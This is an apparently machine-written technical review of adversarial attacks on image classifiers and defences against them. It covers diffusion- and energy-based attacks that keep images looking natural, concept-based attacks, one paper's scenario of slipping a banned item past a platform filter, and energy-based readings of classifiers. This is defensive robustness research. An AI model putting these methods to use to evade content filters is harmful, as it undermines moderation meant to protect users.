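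A third account concerns features rather than geometry. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial images, each labelled with the wrong class the attack had aimed for, and it still classified many ordinary test images correctly. They attribute this to "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that people do not notice. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they add that a model may do well on standard image datasets without using any information that people find meaningful. Shamir and colleagues explain the same experiment by geometry: the mislabelled images form a slightly displaced manifold, and a decision boundary that follows it closely and then forms dimples ends up close to the original boundary. They regard the two accounts as complementary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still calls the existence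 of adversarial examples an open problem.

### Tests from 2026

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the whole region of pixel space that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident, then measured how many directions the samples varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. They argue that a region that spreads through nearly the whole space comes close to every image, whether or not the boundary stays close to the manifold. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, and images lay farther from their regions.

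That correlation does not show which is the cause and which is the effect. The samples begin as noise, which varies in every direction. If a short climb is enough to make the network confident, the samples will stay near their starting points and keep most of that variation. Their high dimension would then be partly a result of the network's fragility.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they found the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each direction, and for an ordinarily trained network the changes only became visible beyond the fiftieth. The training method affected the distance much more than the architecture or test accuracy,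 which agrees with Stutz and colleagues' finding for norm-bounded attacks.

The closeness of the boundary fits the dimpled manifold model better than its shape does. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to deepen the dimples and force the boundary into sharper turns, but Paiton and colleagues found that it made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between test images. Paiton and colleagues did not estimate the image manifold, so their measurements cannot show which of the 50 directions lead off it.

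## Adversarial images as samples from a product of two distributions

Outside synthetic datasets, an attacker has no equation for the manifold and so cannot confine the search to it. The attacker can still favour some directions over others by penalising changes to which a model of natural images assigns low probability. Zhang and colleagues derive such a preference from the oldest attack objective in the field. They treat an adversarial image as a random draw from the product of two distributions, one favouring images that resemble the original and the other favouring images that the classifier gets wrong. Pixel distance gives one possible choice for the first distribution, which an attacker can replace with a better one.

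### From a penalty to a product

Szegedy and colleagues had replaced their constrained search with a weighted sum. Let $D(x_{\text{ori}},x)$ be the distance between the original image and a candidate $x$, and let $f(x,y_{\text{tar}})$ be the victim classifier's loss for the target label. The sum is

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=c_1\,D(x_{\text{ori}},x)+c_2\,f(x,y_{\text{tar}}).$$

An optimiser looks for the single image with the lowest $\mathcal{L}$. Zhang and colleagues run Langevin dynamics on $\mathcal{L}$ instead, with a projection that returns every pixel to the range from 0 to 1 after each step. Under known convergence results, the samples settle into a density proportional to $\exp(-\mathcal{L}(x))$, so the attack objective is an energy. The exponential of a sum is a product, which gives

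$$p_{\text{adv}}(x\mid x_{\text{ori}},y_{\text{tar}})\;\propto\;\underbrace{\exp(-c_1 D(x_{\text{ori}},x))}_{p_{\text{dis}}}\;\underbrace{\exp(-c_2 f(x,y_{\text{tar}}))}_{p_{\text{vic}}}.$$

They call $p_{\text{dis}}$ the distance distribution and $p_{\text{vic}}$ the victim distribution. The objective is unchanged, but the attack now returns a range of images instead of a single optimum.

If $D$ is the squared Euclidean distance, then $p_{\text{dis}}\propto\exp(-c_1\|x-x_{\text{ori}}\|_2^2)$, which is a Gaussian centred on the original with variance $1/(2c_1)$ in every pixel. The hard limit in PGD corresponds to a $p_{\text{dis}}$ that is constant inside the permitted range and zero outside it. Neither choice contains information about how images vary. Under the Gaussian, adding a patch of static and tilting the digit slightly produce images with the same density if both images are the same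 pixel distance from the original.

Once the distance is expressed as a probability distribution, it can be any distribution whose samples resemble the original image. A generative model can learn this distribution, so it doesn't have to come from a formula.

### A Gaussian example

A case with two directions shows how much depends on $p_{\text{dis}}$. Let it be Gaussian around the original with covariance $\Sigma$. Let the logit of the target label (the raw score that the network later converts into a probability) be linear in the image with gradient $w$, and let the attack use minus the logit as its loss. The log of the product is then

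$$-\tfrac12(x-x_{\text{ori}})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-x_{\text{ori}})+c\,w^\top x+\text{constant}.$$

Completing the square turns this into another Gaussian with the same covariance, whose mean is $x_{\text{ori}}+c\,\Sigma w$. The prior's covariance therefore multiplies the classifier's gradient, stretching it in directions where the prior has high variance and shrinking it where the variance is low.

Now suppose that natural images have a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and only 0.01 along the second, so the first axis is the manifold. Let $w=(1,10)$ and $c=2$. The classifier then responds ten times as strongly to a move off the manifold as to one along it, roughly as in the dimpled manifold model.

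| Prior | Variances | Mean shift $c\,\Sigma w$ | Distance off the manifold | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic (pixel distance) | 0.01 and 0.01 | (0.02, 0.2) | 20 standard deviations | 2.02 |
| Matched to the data | 1 and 0.0001 | (2, 0.002) | 0.2 standard deviations | 2.02 |

Both attacks raise the logit by the same amount, but the first moves almost entirely off the manifold and the second almost entirely along it. The isotropic prior would be a bad model of the data even without an attack, because when $c$ is zero its samples scatter off the manifold with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the natural spread.

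The rises agree because each equals $c\,w^\top\Sigma w$, where $w^\top\Sigma w$ is the variance of the logit under the prior, 1.01 in both rows. An attacker can therefore exploit only changes that the prior permits and the classifier responds to. An attack through a prior under which the logit hardly varies would achieve very little, while a wider prior makes the attack stronger at the same $c$.

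An image can stay on the manifold and still change class. Under the matched prior, the attack moves the image by two standard deviations of natural variation. If the first axis measures how far the gaps on the left side of a 3 have closed, this shift might turn the 3 into an 8, and a classifier that labels it "8" would be correct. Under the isotropic prior, the attack moves the image by only 0.02 in that direction, so the digit remains a 3. A prior wide enough to allow a strong attack on the manifold can therefore include other classes, unless its density drops where the label changes.

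### Learning what may change

Zhang and colleagues try to keep the label by fitting $p_{\text{dis}}$ to a single image. They do this in two ways.

For handwritten digits, they train an energy-based model on many transformed copies of the original. They use transformations that the researcher believes preserve the meaning, here shifts, rotations and smooth distortions. To distort a digit, they lay a 5-by-5 grid of points over it, move each point by a random amount, and bend the image smoothly to follow. Without these distortions, the model tends to overfit to the copies. The researcher's belief about meaning has to be sensible, because a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9, and a model trained on such copies would treat both as versions of the original.

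The constant $Z_\theta$ complicates the training, but the gradient of the negative log-likelihood takes a convenient form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta E_\theta(x)\big].$$

Descending it lowers the energy of the transformed copies and raises the energy of images that the model currently generates. Sampling the generated images with Langevin dynamics avoids computing $Z_\theta$.

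For photographs, a list of transformations would miss most of what can change. Zhang and colleagues instead take a diffusion model pretrained on a large collection of images and fine-tune it on the one photograph. They rely on such models being able to generalise from a single picture to plausible variations of it. The fine-tuned model then determines which changes preserve meaning, but nobody can read its criteria as they could read a list of transformations.

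### Sampling with an energy-based model

With a learned energy in place of the distance, the score of the product is the sum of two gradients. Setting $c_1=1$ and writing $c$ for $c_2$, one step of the attack is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(c\,\nabla_x f(x_k,y_{\text{tar}})+\nabla_x E_\theta(x_k)\Big)+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_k,\qquad \xi_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The attack starts from Gaussian noise, so its only information about the original image comes from $E_\theta$. The energy network here is separate from the victim classifier, although an attacker can also derive an energy from the classifier itself.

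The choice of $f$ affects what the samples look like. Zhang and colleagues sampled from $p_{\text{vic}}$ alone, with no prior. The samples showed vague outlines of the target digit for an ordinary MNIST classifier and clear digits for an adversarially trained one. An attack on a robust classifier therefore pulls the image towards something that looks like the target class. With a Gaussian prior, the samples showed traces of both the original digit and the target.

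To reduce this, they replaced cross-entropy on MNIST with a loss that Carlini and Wagner had proposed in 2017,

$$f_{\text{CW}}(x,y_{\text{tar}})=\max\Big(\max_{y\neq y_{\text{tar}}}g(x)[y]-g(x)[y_{\text{tar}}],\;0\Big),$$

where $g(x)[y]$ is the logit for label $y$. This loss falls to zero as soon as the target label leads. Cross-entropy, by contrast, continues to reward higher confidence after the classifier has already made the mistake.

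Wherever the attack succeeds, $f_{\text{CW}}$ is flat, so $p_{\text{vic}}$ is constant and $p_{\text{adv}}$ is proportional to $p_{\text{dis}}$. If the sampler were exact and the attacker discarded the failures, the remaining images would be exact samples from $p_{\text{dis}}$, restricted to the region where the classifier assigns the target label. The value of $c$ would only affect how many images remain. If $p_{\text{dis}}$ also matched the true distribution of images with the original label, these images would be natural errors of the classifier, which Stutz and colleagues would count as generalization errors. The quality of the attack would therefore depend entirely on how accurate the prior is in the region where the classifier fails.

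### Sampling with a diffusion model

A diffusion model builds an image over $T$ steps, but the victim distribution concerns only the finished image $x_0$, which does not exist until the last one. Zhang and colleagues get round this by splitting $p_{\text{vic}}(x_0)$ into $T$ equal factors $p_{\text{vic}}(x_0)^{1/T}$ and assigning one to each step. In place of the unknown $x_0$ they use the denoised estimate $\hat x_{0|t}$, which is itself inaccurate while the image is still noisy. Each step then samples from the product of one such factor and the model's ordinary reverse step. The product is again close to a Gaussian. Its covariance is that of the ordinary step, and its mean moves by

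$$\frac{c}{T}\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,g,$$

where $g=-\nabla f(\hat x_{0|t},y_{\text{tar}})$ points towards a lower loss for the target label.

The derivation applies the Gaussian example to each reverse step. With many steps, the variance of each one is small, and over that range $\log p_{\text{vic}}^{1/T}$ is nearly linear with gradient $(c/T)\,g$. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean by the covariance times the gradient of that function. The theorem evaluates $g$ at the predicted mean $\mu_\theta(x_t)$, while the algorithm evaluates it at the current image $x_t$, on the assumption that the two gradients are close.

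The formula is classifier guidance with strength $c/T$, except that the classifier receives the denoised estimate. The division by $T$ is odd because, by Bayes' rule, a sampler that targets the product should add the full gradient at every step. The Gaussian case confirms this, since steps with the full gradient reproduce the shift $c\,\Sigma w$, while steps with $1/T$ of the gradient reach only $1/T$ of that shift. The smaller steps don't add up to the full shift because each step draws from a renormalised distribution, and the renormalisation cancels most of the factor added one step earlier. In the diffusion version, it is therefore safer to treat $c$ as a parameter to tune, since it need not equal the exponent in $p_{\text{adv}}$.

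An attacker who wants to keep more of the original photograph can also add a moderate amount of noise to it and start the reverse process from there, skipping the early steps.

### Handwritten digits

In the MNIST experiment, Zhang and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They took 20 test images of each digit and targeted all nine wrong labels for each image, producing 1,800 adversarial images per method. They compared the energy-based attack with PGD, with the same product attack under a Gaussian prior, and with stAdv, which displaces pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. They tuned every method so that about 90% of its images would keep the original digit. Five annotators then had ten seconds per image to say which digit they saw.

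| Share of images (%) | PGD | Gaussian prior | stAdv | Learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators named the original digit | 88.4 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 |
| Fooled the network under attack | 25.3 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 100.0 |
| Fooled the same design without adversarial training | 15.1 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 61.4 |
| Fooled a ResNet without adversarial training | 10.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 | 24.3 |
| Fooled a ResNet with adversarial training | 7.2 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
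| Fooled a certified defence | 10.7 | 12.3 | 20.8 | 39.2 |

The 100% success rate follows from rejection sampling, because the attack draws many samples and discards those that the victim classifies correctly. An auxiliary classifier then ranks the remaining samples by how probable the original digit is. The attack keeps the top share and, from these, returns the images with the lowest energy. The annotators' 92.6% is therefore partly due to this filtering for the original digit.

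The table cannot separate the benefit of a learned prior from the benefit of choosing among many samples. The Gaussian version would be the natural control, since it uses the same loss with a different prior, but its 30.2% success rate against the victim shows that its images did not go through the same filter. This also affects the other rows, because an image that has fooled one network is more likely to fool another. If all the Gaussian images that transferred had also fooled the victim, the transfer rates among the images that fooled the victim would be about 58%, 36%, 29% and 41%, close to the learned prior's rates in two rows and higher in the other two. These rates are upper limits, and the successful Gaussian images may be the same ones that people misread.

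The learned prior's advantage is clearer in the images. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted each method so that most of its images barely fooled the network, PGD destroyed many digits and the Gaussian version left overlapping shadows. With stAdv, most of the attacked 1s took on the shape of the target digit. The learned prior preserved the digits best, though Zhang and colleagues judged this by eye.

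### Photographs

For ImageNet, the same group chose 1,000 images without people in them and fine-tuned a diffusion model on each. They made one adversarial version per image against ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, and counted any wrong label as a success. They compared the results with four attacks that change colours. Annotators saw the original next to the adversarial version and had to pick the one a computer had modified. If the two were indistinguishable, annotators would mistake the original for the altered image 50% of the time.

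| Attack | Annotators picked the original (%) | Fooled ResNet-50 (%) | Average over eight other classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2.6 | 94.2 | 66.2 |
| ColorFool | 6.7 | 90.4 | 50.3 |
| ACE | 11.2 | 91.2 | 49.9 |
| cAdv | 16.9 | 93.3 | 55.2 |
| Diffusion prior, $c=5$ | 31.2 | 84.5 | 51.6 |
| Diffusion prior, $c=10$ | 28.3 | 88.4 | 55.9 |
| Diffusion prior, $c=20$ | 25.4 | 91.3 | 59.6 |

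Raising $c$ gives the classifier's gradient more weight relative to the prior, so the images fool the classifier more often but are easier to spot. This trade-off is visible because the images were not filtered to keep only the successful ones, as the success rates below 100% show. The diffusion attack with $c=20$ and ACE fooled ResNet-50 almost equally often, which makes them fair to compare. Annotators mistook the original for the altered image in 25.4% of pairs with the diffusion prior and 11.2% with ACE. The diffusion attack also transferred better than ACE. NCF transferred best, but people nearly always recognised its images by their strange colours.

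Even at $c=5$, annotators found the altered image in about 69% of the pairs, well above chance. The experiment has no condition with $c=0$, where the diffusion model would regenerate the photograph without any attack, so an unknown number of these detections may come from the model's own artefacts. The annotators also never said what the pictures showed, so the ImageNet study tests only whether the images look real. The MNIST study does test label preservation, but it doesn't measure realism.

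The computation required is another obstacle, because every image needs its own trained model. Zhang and colleagues call this the main limitation and hope that faster fine-tuning methods will ease it.

### From one image to a concept

A prior around a single photograph is narrow, and in the Gaussian example a narrow prior limits how far the logit can rise. In *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) widen the prior by replacing $x_{\text{ori}}$ with a set of pictures of the same thing, such as one particular corgi in different poses and places, and fitting $p_{\text{dis}}$ to the whole set. The attack on one photograph is the special case in which the set has one member. With a larger set, the attack generates a new picture of the corgi that the classifier mislabels. The picture must preserve the dog's identity, but it doesn't have to stay close to an original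 photograph. The paper imagines a seller who wants buyers to recognise a particular banned item in a picture that gets past a platform's filter.

The theoretical argument supposes that $p_{\text{dis}}$ is proportional to $\exp(-\beta D(x,\mu))$, with $\mu$ as the centre of the concept, so that a smaller $\beta$ means a wider distribution. They measure the gap between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. Differentiating gives

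$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{vic}}\,\|\,p_{\text{dis}})=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{vic}}}[D(x,\mu)]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[D(x,\mu)].$$

Images that the classifier assigns to the target class are typically farther from the concept than the concept's own images are. When they are, the right-hand side is positive, and widening the prior reduces the divergence.

They measured the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\|p_{\text{vic}})$. For each of 26 concepts, they estimated the difference in this divergence between the wide prior and a prior around one image. Averaged over 30 target classes, the divergence was lower with the wide prior for every concept, although for several concepts the spread across classes was larger than the average difference. This is weaker support than it appears, because the KL divergence is not symmetric, and in this direction it contains the term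 $-H(p_{\text{dis}})$, where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of spread. A wider prior has a higher entropy, which lowers the divergence even when its images fool the classifier no more often.

The attack results are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues started from a public set of photographs of 30 objects, toys and animals, with five or six pictures of each. For 26 of these, they generated 30 more pictures with Stable Diffusion XL, using prompts from GPT-4o to vary the pose, viewpoint and background. They then fine-tuned a diffusion model on each of the 26 and attacked ResNet-50 with 30 target labels, giving 780 images per method. The attack drew ten samples for each image and kept the best. ResNet-50 assigned the exact target label in 97.82% of cases, compared with 59.23% for the version of the attack built around one image.

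Both versions chose from ten samples, and the numbers for smaller selections show what the choice contributed:

| Samples drawn | Prior around one image (%) | Prior around a concept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.03 | 81.41 |
| 5 | 50.38 | 96.28 |
| 10 | 59.23 | 97.82 |

With a single sample and no selection, the wider prior roughly tripled the success rate. The MNIST experiment lacks this comparison. If every sample in the left column had an independent 26% chance of success, ten would produce at least one success about 95% of the time, but the actual figure was 59%. Some combinations of image and target must therefore be nearly impossible with the narrow prior, however many samples one draws.

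Five annotators judged whether each adversarial picture showed the same item as the original. They accepted 96.5% of the concept attack's pictures when it broke ties among its ten samples by taking the one with the lowest confidence in the target label. When it took the one with the highest confidence, they accepted 88.1%, against 80.4% for the version around one image. The instructions suited the concept attack, since they allowed for differences in accessories and told annotators to reject pictures with a clear colour change that affected recognition. Annotators accepted only 18.6% of the pictures from NCF, which alters colours. They were not asked whether the pictures looked real, and automatic quality scores were used instead.

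The images transferred poorly. No other classifier gave the target label as its top prediction for more than 2.8% of the pictures chosen for high confidence. The product formula suggests that this is because the samples gather where $p_{\text{dis}}$ overlaps with the victim distribution of one network, and another network may make its errors elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues observe that attacks that transfer much better tend to add features of the target class to the picture. Every competent classifier detects these features, but they would spoil the identity that Zhang and colleagues want to preserve. A targeted attack is also a harder test than the ImageNet experiment above, where any wrong label counted.

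Fine-tuning the wide prior takes about eight hours per concept on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 20 minutes when training on a single image. Training can run longer because 30 varied pictures keep the model from collapsing onto one of them.

### Training a classifier against the product

The attack on MNIST defeated an adversarially trained network, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on only norm-bounded adversarial examples. A developer who expected this attack could train on its images instead, though this would probably reduce accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) base a training method on the product formulation, but they use a Gaussian $p_{\text{dis}}$ rather than a learned one.

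Their idea is that adversarial examples become rarer when $p_{\text{dis}}$ and $p_{\text{vic}}$ overlap less, so training should push the two apart. They define the victim distribution for any wrong label, $p_{\text{vic}}(x)\propto\exp(c_2 f(x,y_{\text{ori}}))$, where $f$ is now the loss for the correct label. The goal is probabilistic robustness (PR), the probability that the classifier still answers correctly when the input is a random sample from $p_{\text{dis}}$. A norm-bounded attack looks for the worst perturbation, while PR asks how common harmful perturbations are. The main theorem bounds PR from below:

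$$\mathrm{PR}\;\ge\;1-\frac{\log Z_{\text{vic}}-H(p_{\text{dis}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{dis}}\,\|\,p_{\text{vic}})}{\gamma_*}.$$

Here $Z_{\text{vic}}$ is the normalising constant of $p_{\text{vic}}$, and $\gamma_*$ is the lowest value that $c_2 f$ takes on any misclassified image.

The proof begins by writing out the KL divergence, which shows that the whole numerator equals $\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{dis}}}[c_2 f]$, the average scaled loss under random perturbations. Each misclassified sample contributes at least $\gamma_*$ times its probability to that average, so the probability of an error cannot exceed the average divided by $\gamma_*$. When a classifier mislabels an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. An average loss of 0.1 under noise therefore guarantees a PR of at least about 86%, while an average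 above 0.69 may guarantee nothing.

This also means that raising the numerator's KL term while accounting for $Z_{\text{vic}}$ amounts to lowering the average loss on noisy images. Training on images with Gaussian noise would do that directly. The new method instead draws adversarial samples by Langevin dynamics and weights each in proportion to $\exp(-c_2 f)$, so the hardest samples count least. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough samples per image, these weights exactly undo the adversarial sampling and recover the gradient for Gaussian noise.

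The practical algorithm draws one perturbation for each image in a batch. With the full weights, the easiest images would dominate training, so Zhang and colleagues replace $c_2=0.42$ in the weights with $\beta=0.001$. An image whose loss is 10 higher than another's then gets only about 1% less weight, so the method is close to unweighted adversarial training on Langevin samples. They prove that a looser bound on PR still holds after this change.

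They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, using two network designs and four noise levels. The method had the highest PR in all 16 combinations, often by less than a percentage point. With the larger network on CIFAR-100 at the highest noise level, its PR was 67.1%, compared with 66.5% for MART, the best of the other training methods, and 59.0% for ordinary PGD training. But the same network was less resistant to the worst case, classifying 17.3% of the images correctly under a PGD attack, compared with 24.0% after PGD training.

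Zhang and colleagues credit the weights for much of the gain, since PR fell to 64.0% without them. But the weights differ by only about 1%, which seems too little to explain the drop. On the smaller network, PR was 59.8% with or without them, and the results are single numbers with no spread over repeated training runs. The sampling may well account for most of the improvement. The theorem holds for any density $p_{\text{dis}}$, including one from a generative model, but the experiments measure robustness only to random noise around an image, not to changes in pose, shape or background.

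## Using the attacked classifier itself as an energy-based model

The product attack adds two energies, one from a model of images and one from the victim classifier's loss. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed that a classifier's output defines both. An attacker or defender could then compute an image's plausibility from the victim classifier without training a second network, but the image energy is a poor guide to whether an image lies on the data manifold.

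### From logits to energies

A classifier with $K$ classes converts its logits $f(x)[k]$ into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)[y])}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(f(x)[k])}.$$

Grathwohl and colleagues read the numerator as an unnormalised density over images and labels together, $p(x,y)=\exp(f(x)[y])/Z$. Summing over the labels gives a density for the image alone. The two energies are therefore

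$$E(x,y)=-f(x)[y],\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(f(x)[k]).$$

The first is the joint energy, and the second is the marginal energy. Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the softmax formula, so the classifier's predictions do not change. Grathwohl and colleagues call a classifier interpreted this way a Joint Energy-based Model (JEM).

Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes $E(x)$ but not the class probabilities. The construction uses this freedom, which ordinary classifiers leave unused.

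Taking logarithms shows that the usual cross-entropy loss is the difference between the two energies:

$$L(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)=E(x,y)-E(x).$$

Suppose an attacker uses $E(x)$ as the prior in the product attack and gives the loss for a target label $t$ the weight $c$. The total energy is then

$$E(x)+c\,L(x,t)=(1-c)\,E(x)+c\,E(x,t).$$

At $c=1$ the marginal energy drops out, and the attack raises the logit of the target class $t$. If the network were a perfect model of images, Langevin dynamics on this energy would sample real images of class $t$, which would not be adversarial. Preserving the original label requires a separate prior, such as the energy that Zhang and colleagues train around one image.

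### A three-class example

The table uses the example of a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks that is given a photograph of a cat. The second and third rows follow an attack that raises the loss for "cat". The last row has the same probabilities as the third, but every logit is 6 lower.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | $p(\text{cat})$ | $p(\text{dog})$ | $E(x,\text{cat})$ | $E(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
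| Clean | 5, 2, 0 | 0.947 | 0.047 | −5 | −5.05 |
| Halfway, on the decision boundary | 3, 3, 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | −3 | −3.72 |
| End of the attack | 4, 9, 0 | 0.007 | 0.993 | −4 | −9.01 |
| Same probabilities, lower logits | −2, 3, −6 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 2 | −3.01 |

At the end of the attack the label is "dog", and the marginal energy has fallen by about 3.95, so under this model the attacked image is about 52 times as probable as the original photograph. But the joint energy with the true label has risen from −5 to −4. Whether adversarial images have high or low energy can therefore depend on which of the two energies a paper uses.

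The energy also rises before it falls. While "cat" has the largest logit, $E(x)$ is close to minus the cat logit, so it rises as the attack pushes that logit down. Once "dog" has the largest logit, $E(x)$ is close to minus the dog logit and falls as that logit increases. An attack that stops at the decision boundary therefore leaves the energy higher than it was at the start.

In the last row, the attack is equally successful and the loss for "cat" is again 5.01, but the image is only about an eighth as probable as the original. Neither a changed label nor a high loss determines which way the marginal energy moves.

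### Measured energies of attacked images

In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) measured both energies under nine attacks. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had no adversarial training and classified 94.78% of clean test images correctly. Most of the attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255.

Untargeted PGD, which only tries to raise the loss for the correct label, reduced accuracy to zero. It also lowered the marginal energy so much that the energies of attacked and clean images barely overlapped. The energy fell further as the attack took more steps at the same pixel limit. Beadini and Masi (2023) had already seen this pattern. APGD-T, a targeted attack from the AutoAttack test suite, raised the marginal energy instead.

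Mirza and colleagues explain the contrast through the directions that the attacks follow:

$$\text{untargeted: }\ \nabla_x E(x,y)-\nabla_x E(x),\qquad \text{targeted: }\ -\nabla_x E(x,t)+\nabla_x E(x).$$

The term $-\nabla_x E(x)$ is the score, so an untargeted attack includes a push towards images that the model considers more probable. A targeted attack includes the opposite push, towards less probable images. These terms suggest which way the energy will move but don't guarantee it, because each attack also changes the joint energy, which can move the marginal energy in the same direction, and any shift common to all logits cancels in both formulas. In the example, a targeted attack on "dog" could end in either the third or the fourth row with the same loss.

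The contrast does not hold for every attack. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, raised the energy much as the targeted attack did. Square, which works without gradients, and two versions of the Carlini and Wagner attack, one of them targeted, produced images whose energies largely overlapped with those of clean images. The example may explain some of this, because attacks that look for a minimal change end near the decision boundary, before the wrong logit has grown large.

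An attack can also lower the energy without causing a misclassification. One version of PGD maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions before and after the attack. It lowered the marginal energy about as much as ordinary PGD, but the network still classified roughly 30% of the images correctly. For some images, the attack raised the correct label's logit.

A follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025), extended the comparison to ImageNet and to more attacks, including the single-step fast gradient sign method. It again found that attacks differ in how they shift the energies of ordinary networks.

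Both papers also track the gap $\Delta E=E(x)-E(x^\star)$ between a training image $x$ and its attacked version $x^\star$ while the victim is trained adversarially. For most of standard adversarial training, the gap stays near zero. Late in training, it drops steeply while the error on attacked test images rises, a failure known as robust overfitting. A negative gap means that the attacked images have higher marginal energy than the originals, even though the attack is untargeted PGD. In single-step training, the gap can instead jump upwards when the network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD, which means that the attacked images have lower energy. The claim that untargeted attacks lower the energy and targeted ones raise it therefore holds for PGD and APGD-T on the ordinary network, but it depends on both the attack and the training.

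### Why low energy is weak evidence

Mirza and colleagues write that the low energies of attacked images make them more likely than natural images only from the model's perspective, and they cite Stutz and colleagues' evidence that norm-bounded attacks leave the data manifold. The abstract on the conference page for the 2024 paper lacks this qualification and calls the attacked images "much more in-distribution" than the original data.

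PGD computes its steps from the victim's logits, and $E(x)$ summarizes the same logits. If the network responds to a meaningless pattern with a very large dog logit, PGD will find the pattern because it causes an error, and the large logit will also lower the marginal energy. The low energy is therefore not independent evidence that the image is plausible.

Ordinary training also does not constrain $E(x)$ to describe images. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits, so adding any function of the image, such as its average brightness, to every logit would leave the network's predictions, loss and vulnerability to attack exactly the same but change how it ranks images by energy. Zhu, Ma and colleagues saw a sign of this missing constraint in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021). During adversarial training, each update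 reliably lowered the joint energy of attacked images with their true label, while the change in their marginal energy fluctuated around zero.

The energies of clean images support the same conclusion. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Mirza and colleagues found a mean marginal energy of −7.80 for training images the network classified correctly and −4.34 for those it misclassified. All of these images are real photographs, so the difference reflects how easily the network classifies an image more than whether the image could occur.

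### Energies trained on images

An energy gains some meaning when training includes the image density. Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM on both parts of the joint probability:

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification objective. For the second, they trained the marginal energy against samples from the model, as with the energy-based prior for digits. This constrains the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy leaves free. The resulting network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network of similar design.

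Even this energy is only a rough guide to whether an image resembles the training data. Grathwohl and colleagues tested whether JEM gave CIFAR-10 images a higher density than images from other sources. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image receives a higher density than a random image from the other source. Guessing would give 0.5. JEM's AUROC was 0.67 against photographs of house numbers and 0.75 against faces. Against a blank image it was 0.51, which means nearly half of the CIFAR-10 images received a lower density than the blank one.

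Among its own samples, the model also gives simple pictures the highest density. The 100 samples with the highest density were all cars, and within each class the highest-density samples showed centred objects on white backgrounds. Grathwohl and colleagues got better results with the size of the density's gradient. A high-density point is untypical if the density drops steeply around it, so they used a small gradient as a sign of typical data. This raised the AUROC to 0.83 for house numbers and 0.75 for blank images.

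JEM is still the network under attack, so the problem of using one function twice remains. Training the energy in a separate network avoids this, provided that the attacker does not use that network too. Zhang and colleagues' attack does use its separate energy network, and the resulting images have low energy partly because the sampler favors low energy. A later test with an independent diffusion model has the advantage that the attack did not use the model that supplies the score.

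Training a classifier as an energy-based model of images can nevertheless make it harder to fool. In *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch (2019) trained an energy function for each class. To classify an image, they ran a few sampling steps on it and then chose the class with the lowest energy. The model reached 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it withstood $\ell_\infty$ attacks better than Mądry and colleagues' network when the attacks exceeded about 13 brightness levels. Du and Mordatch's attack did not use gradients through the sampling steps. When Grathwohl and colleagues attacked the model using those gradients, it outperformed their own adversarially trained comparison model only beyond 18 levels.

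Grathwohl and colleagues found JEM considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier, but when Zhu and colleagues attacked the published model with 20 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255, it classified only 6.11% of the images correctly.

### Images generated by classifiers

If a classifier defines an energy, one can sample images from it. Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and searched for images that each network labelled "car" with more than 90% confidence. For the ordinary classifier, the search produced unstructured noise. For an adversarially trained network, it produced images with some structure but no realistic cars, and for JEM, it produced images with recognisable parts of cars.

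Adversarially trained classifiers generate much better images from a favourable starting point. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the real images of a class, drew a starting image from it, and then adjusted it to lower the cross-entropy loss for that class. The results were surprisingly good for a network not trained to generate images.

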